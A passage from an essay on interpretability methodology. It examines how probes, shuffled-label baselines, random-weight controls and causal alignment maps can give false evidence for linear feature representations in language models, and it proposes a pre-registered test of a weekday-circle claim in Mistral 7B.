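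Lee and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix on earlier probing research. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to separate what a probe finds in a representation from what the probe learns by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argued for interpreting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, and Voita and Titov measured how much data a probe needs to reach good accuracy. The definition includes none of these measures. It sets a tolerance for the loss but doesn't limit the probe's complexity or training data.

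The part about use has similar gaps. It sets no tolerance of its own and does not require the intervention to edit the directions that the probe reads. Replacing the whole activation vector with one from another prompt would often change the output in the expected way, but would provide no evidence about linearity. A useful test must therefore also limit the edit. In distributed alignment search, one of the examples that Lee and colleagues give, the researcher learns a rotation of the activation vector and replaces only a preset number of coordinates.

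Yao and colleagues would add to the list which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. This affects how to set a limit on dimension. Suppose a feature's values have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another, so the first direction holds 90% of the variance. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 3, and adjusting the following weights to compensate, raises its variance to 9 and lowers the first direction's share to 50%. The feature spans two dimensions in both cases. For the vectors that attention heads compare, such a change can leave the model's function unchanged, so a limit stated as "95% of the variance" may reflect the choice of coordinates rather than the model. A limit based on the effect of an intervention avoids this problem.

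### How well shuffled labels fit

A calculation for the days of the week shows how easily a probe can fit a feature with few values. It is an illustration, not a measurement from a model. Take one average activation vector for each day and describe it by its five leading principal components, the number that Engels and colleagues used in their weekday intervention. Then fit an affine function from these five numbers to the day's position on a circle. To see how much of the fit comes from the method alone, assign the seven positions to the days at random:

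1. Consider one coordinate of the circle. After one subtracts the average, its seven labels add up to zero, so they can vary in six independent ways.
2. An affine function of five components can reproduce five of these six, provided none of the components is redundant.
3. Random shuffling favors none of the six, so the function explains 5/6 of the variance on average. The same holds for the circle's other coordinate.

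With k components and m values, the average is k/(m − 1). For five components and twelve months it is 5/11.

| Components used | 7 days | 12 months | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 33% | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% | 5% |
| 6 | 100% | 55% | 6% |

When five components are used to fit the seven days of the week to a circle, they explain at least half of the variance in the circle's coordinates, even if the labels are shuffled. The seven day averages can vary in six independent ways, and five components leave out only one. That one can account for at most one of the circle's two coordinates, which contribute equally to the variance. If one drew the seven average vectors at random from a normal distribution, about one draw in five would fit the circle with at least 95% of the variance explained. For twelve months, the chance is well under one in a thousand.

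These figures apply to averages. Engels and colleagues fitted individual prompts, where scatter within each day would lower the scores. Besides the fit, their evidence included the plane from their dictionary search.

#### Limits, shuffles and held-out values

The table gives a reason to fix the number of dimensions before looking at the data. With two components instead of five, a fit to shuffled weekday labels explains a third of the variance on average, so a fit that explains 95% is much more informative. If two dimensions are too few, the researcher can propose three, but that is a new claim and needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to form it.

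Shuffling the labels gives a baseline for any probe, even when no formula for the baseline exists. Seven days have 5,040 possible orders, but rotating or reflecting an order does not change how well a circle fits. Each distinct arrangement is therefore counted 14 times, which leaves 360. By luck alone, the calendar order would fit better than all the others 1 time in 360. Twelve months have almost 20 million distinct arrangements, so they allow a much stricter test.

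An even better check is to leave out some of the feature's values when fitting the probe. Suppose the researcher fits it to six days of the week and predicts the position of the seventh. With five components and a constant, each coordinate of the circle has six adjustable numbers to match six days, so the probe fits those days perfectly whatever their labels, and only the prediction for the seventh day is evidence. Testing the probe on new sentences about the same six days would not provide this evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix on numbers left out of the fit.

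### What a significance test can show

Some researchers treat the hypothesis as a statistical one, and Lee and colleagues describe two examples. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings align with attributes such as gender, age and occupation more closely than when attributes and embeddings are paired at random. Reizinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear decoders could predict properties of images, such as an object's size or position, from two vision networks significantly better than chance.

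Showing that a probe beats chance falls well short of establishing a linear representation. A probe that is right on 5,200 of 10,000 balanced yes-or-no examples is four standard errors above chance but still wrong almost half the time. Even accuracy far above chance can have another explanation, as Garg showed for the black-and-white probe on the Othello network.

A test also needs a null hypothesis, a description of how activation vectors would look without linear representations. Lee and colleagues argue that any such description requires strong assumptions. For example, rejecting a multivariate normal distribution leaves many other possible distributions, most of which have nothing to do with linear features. Tests that model how the data arose depend on further assumptions that may not hold for other datasets.

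*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using a network with the same architecture but random weights as the null hypothesis. The researcher applies the same method to both networks and counts a finding only if the trained network does better. This comparison would have exposed the problem with the probes of Kutluozen and colleagues, which succeeded on random networks. A narrower control might randomize only one block of the network. But the paper calls passing such a test "a low bar", since it shows that training made a difference but not which representation training produced.

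### Why causal tests need a restricted map

If an intervention can edit a network in any way, a predicted change in the output doesn't prove that the edit affected something the network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, an approach that tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm.

In one of their tasks, a network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. A natural algorithm computes one variable for each pair, "same" or "different", and then compares the two variables. To look for the first variable, the researchers convert the activation vector into new coordinates with a reversible function, the alignment map. They replace the coordinates assigned to that variable with those from another input, convert the result back, and let the network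 continue. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists for any algorithm that solves the task. They assume that the network also solves the task, has enough neurons at suitable layers to match the algorithm's steps, gives every input its own activation vector, and can produce every output from each layer. They also assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of texts is. Such a map can work like a lookup table. It can identify each input from its activation vector and send every edited combination to some vector that makes the network produce the desired output, in which case the algorithm is in the map and not in the network.

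The researchers also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks of adjustable size. On the matching task, the most complex maps scored over 80% on a network with random weights. In a language task, models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models from the Pythia family. These maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

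In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps scored higher roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model had learned anything. This is a reason to keep some linearity constraint, because a test that an untrained model can pass does not measure what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this pattern favors linear representations but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

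If researchers allow only linear maps, they cannot discover a non-linear code, but if they allow every map, they find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and advise deciding case by case. Csordás and colleagues took a middle way with their onion intervention, which was non-linear but used a fixed formula that could not encode a lookup table.

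Testing on held-out values also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes generalization the main criterion. It says that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, but argues that not every such algorithm explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should predict what the network does in new circumstances. For example, a child who can judge whether two faces have the same expression should be able to make a similar judgment about arrows if the child has a general notion of sameness. The paper cites work in which variables found with linear maps alone helped predict how models would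 handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in another currency. It presents this as partial support for linear maps and predicts that researchers will need more complex ones too.

### Linear edits can mislead too

A linear constraint reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output, making the two look like one feature.

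A two-dimensional example shows how. Let the first coordinate store the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and suppose that the choice between "is" and "are" ignores it. The model writes "are" if the second coordinate is positive. Both nouns are singular, so "man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1). Now use the new coordinates

u = x and v = y − x,

which turn "man" into (−1, 0) and "woman" into (1, −2). Replace the u of "man" with the u of "woman" and keep v at 0. Converting back gives x = 1 and y = v + x = 1, so the model writes "are". The edit makes gender appear to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses it that way.

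The researchers found such maps in Pythia-1b for this imaginary rule of grammar. They also found one in Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that seems plausible, whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. The maps were only slightly more flexible than a rotation, adding a linear transformation of two coordinates. The paper proves that, under stricter conditions, rotations alone can also produce false features.

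Two further checks can reveal the problem. The first is to remove the edited subspace and see whether the model still works. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.1% of the addition problems correctly with the plane and 98.8% without it, so the plane was hardly necessary for the task. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. The second check is to map which output each point of the plane produces. For a real feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, unedited inputs already lie in the region that produces their own output. For the false features, all the inputs lay in a region where the edit had no effect, outside the regions that changed the output. Engels and colleagues made a similar map when they varied the radius and angle of the weekday circle.

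### A plan for the weekday claim

The table shows one way to combine these safeguards for the claim that Mistral 7B represents the day of the week in a plane. The numbers are examples, and another researcher might reasonably choose others, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

| What to fix | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Searching for the layer with the most convenient result |
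| Feature | One of seven positions on a circle, in calendar order | Renaming the feature |
| Inputs | A fixed set of sentences, some with wording not used for fitting | Dropping sentences that do not fit |
| Dimensions | Two | Letting the subspace grow |
| Loss and tolerance | Squared error of at most 10% of the variance on days left out of the fit | Moving the threshold |
| Baselines | All 360 orders of the days, and the same network with random weights | Mistaking a flexible method for structure in the model |
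| Intervention | An edit of the plane alone, with at least 80% of the effect of replacing the whole vector | A readout that the model ignores |
| Removal | A clear loss of accuracy on calendar questions without the plane | A false feature made from unrelated directions |

The claim fails if another order of the days fits better, if the left-out days land in the wrong places, or if the edit has little effect. Changing the number of dimensions to one tests the one-direction claim with the same inputs and thresholds. A failure would be a definite result, but it would count only against this claim about this model and layer, which is narrower than what most people mean by "the linear representation hypothesis".

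### When changing the definition is reasonable

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah defended a looser attitude to definitions. Olah expected current definitions to change as understanding improved, thought imperfect theories could still be productive, and recommended *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's book on how mathematical definitions develop.

Lakatos's main example is a formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. One could declare that picture frames are not proper solids, which resembles leaving a feature out of the some-features claim. It is more productive to find the step of the proof that fails for the frame and restrict the formula to solids for which that step works. The new statement is narrower, but it explains the exception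 and specifies where the formula should hold.

Olah's change of definition meets this standard fairly well. Olah stopped requiring features to be one-dimensional because Engels and colleagues had found circular ones. The revised definition still rules out any code in which a longer vector means a different value, although the change could look like an attempt to rescue the hypothesis. Olah published it before Csordás and colleagues described onion representations, a code of this kind that they found in small networks. The definition could still be wrong about larger networks.

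Smith was more wary of such changes. A reader of Smith's essay doubted that an experiment could distinguish a false strong claim from a true one whose features people cannot understand. Smith thought it could, because a structure that clearly serves a purpose in the computation but is hard to describe as a set of independent directions would count against the strong claim. Smith's example was the circles in the work of Engels and colleagues. One might still be able to restate them in terms of directions, but only "by adding a lot of epicycles", the extra circles that astronomers once used to keep the Earth at the center of the planets' motion.

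When another reader asked what "feature" meant, Smith defined it as a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. Smith noted that a vaguer definition could rescue the hypothesis and called this "a common move". Smith also thought the stronger versions seemed to predict that large enough SAEs would converge on one true set of features, perhaps with a visible jump at the right size, but knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

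Smith later thought that the essay should have been more confident, with "is wrong" in the title instead of "could be wrong". Smith believed that researchers had largely moved away from the strong hypothesis and found SAEs more useful for exploration than for discovering a model's true variables. Smith was also skeptical of a version in which directions are a model's main internal format but need not mean anything to people, but considered it more defensible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* develops a claim of this kind and makes predictions about SAEs of different sizes and training data that could have turned out false.
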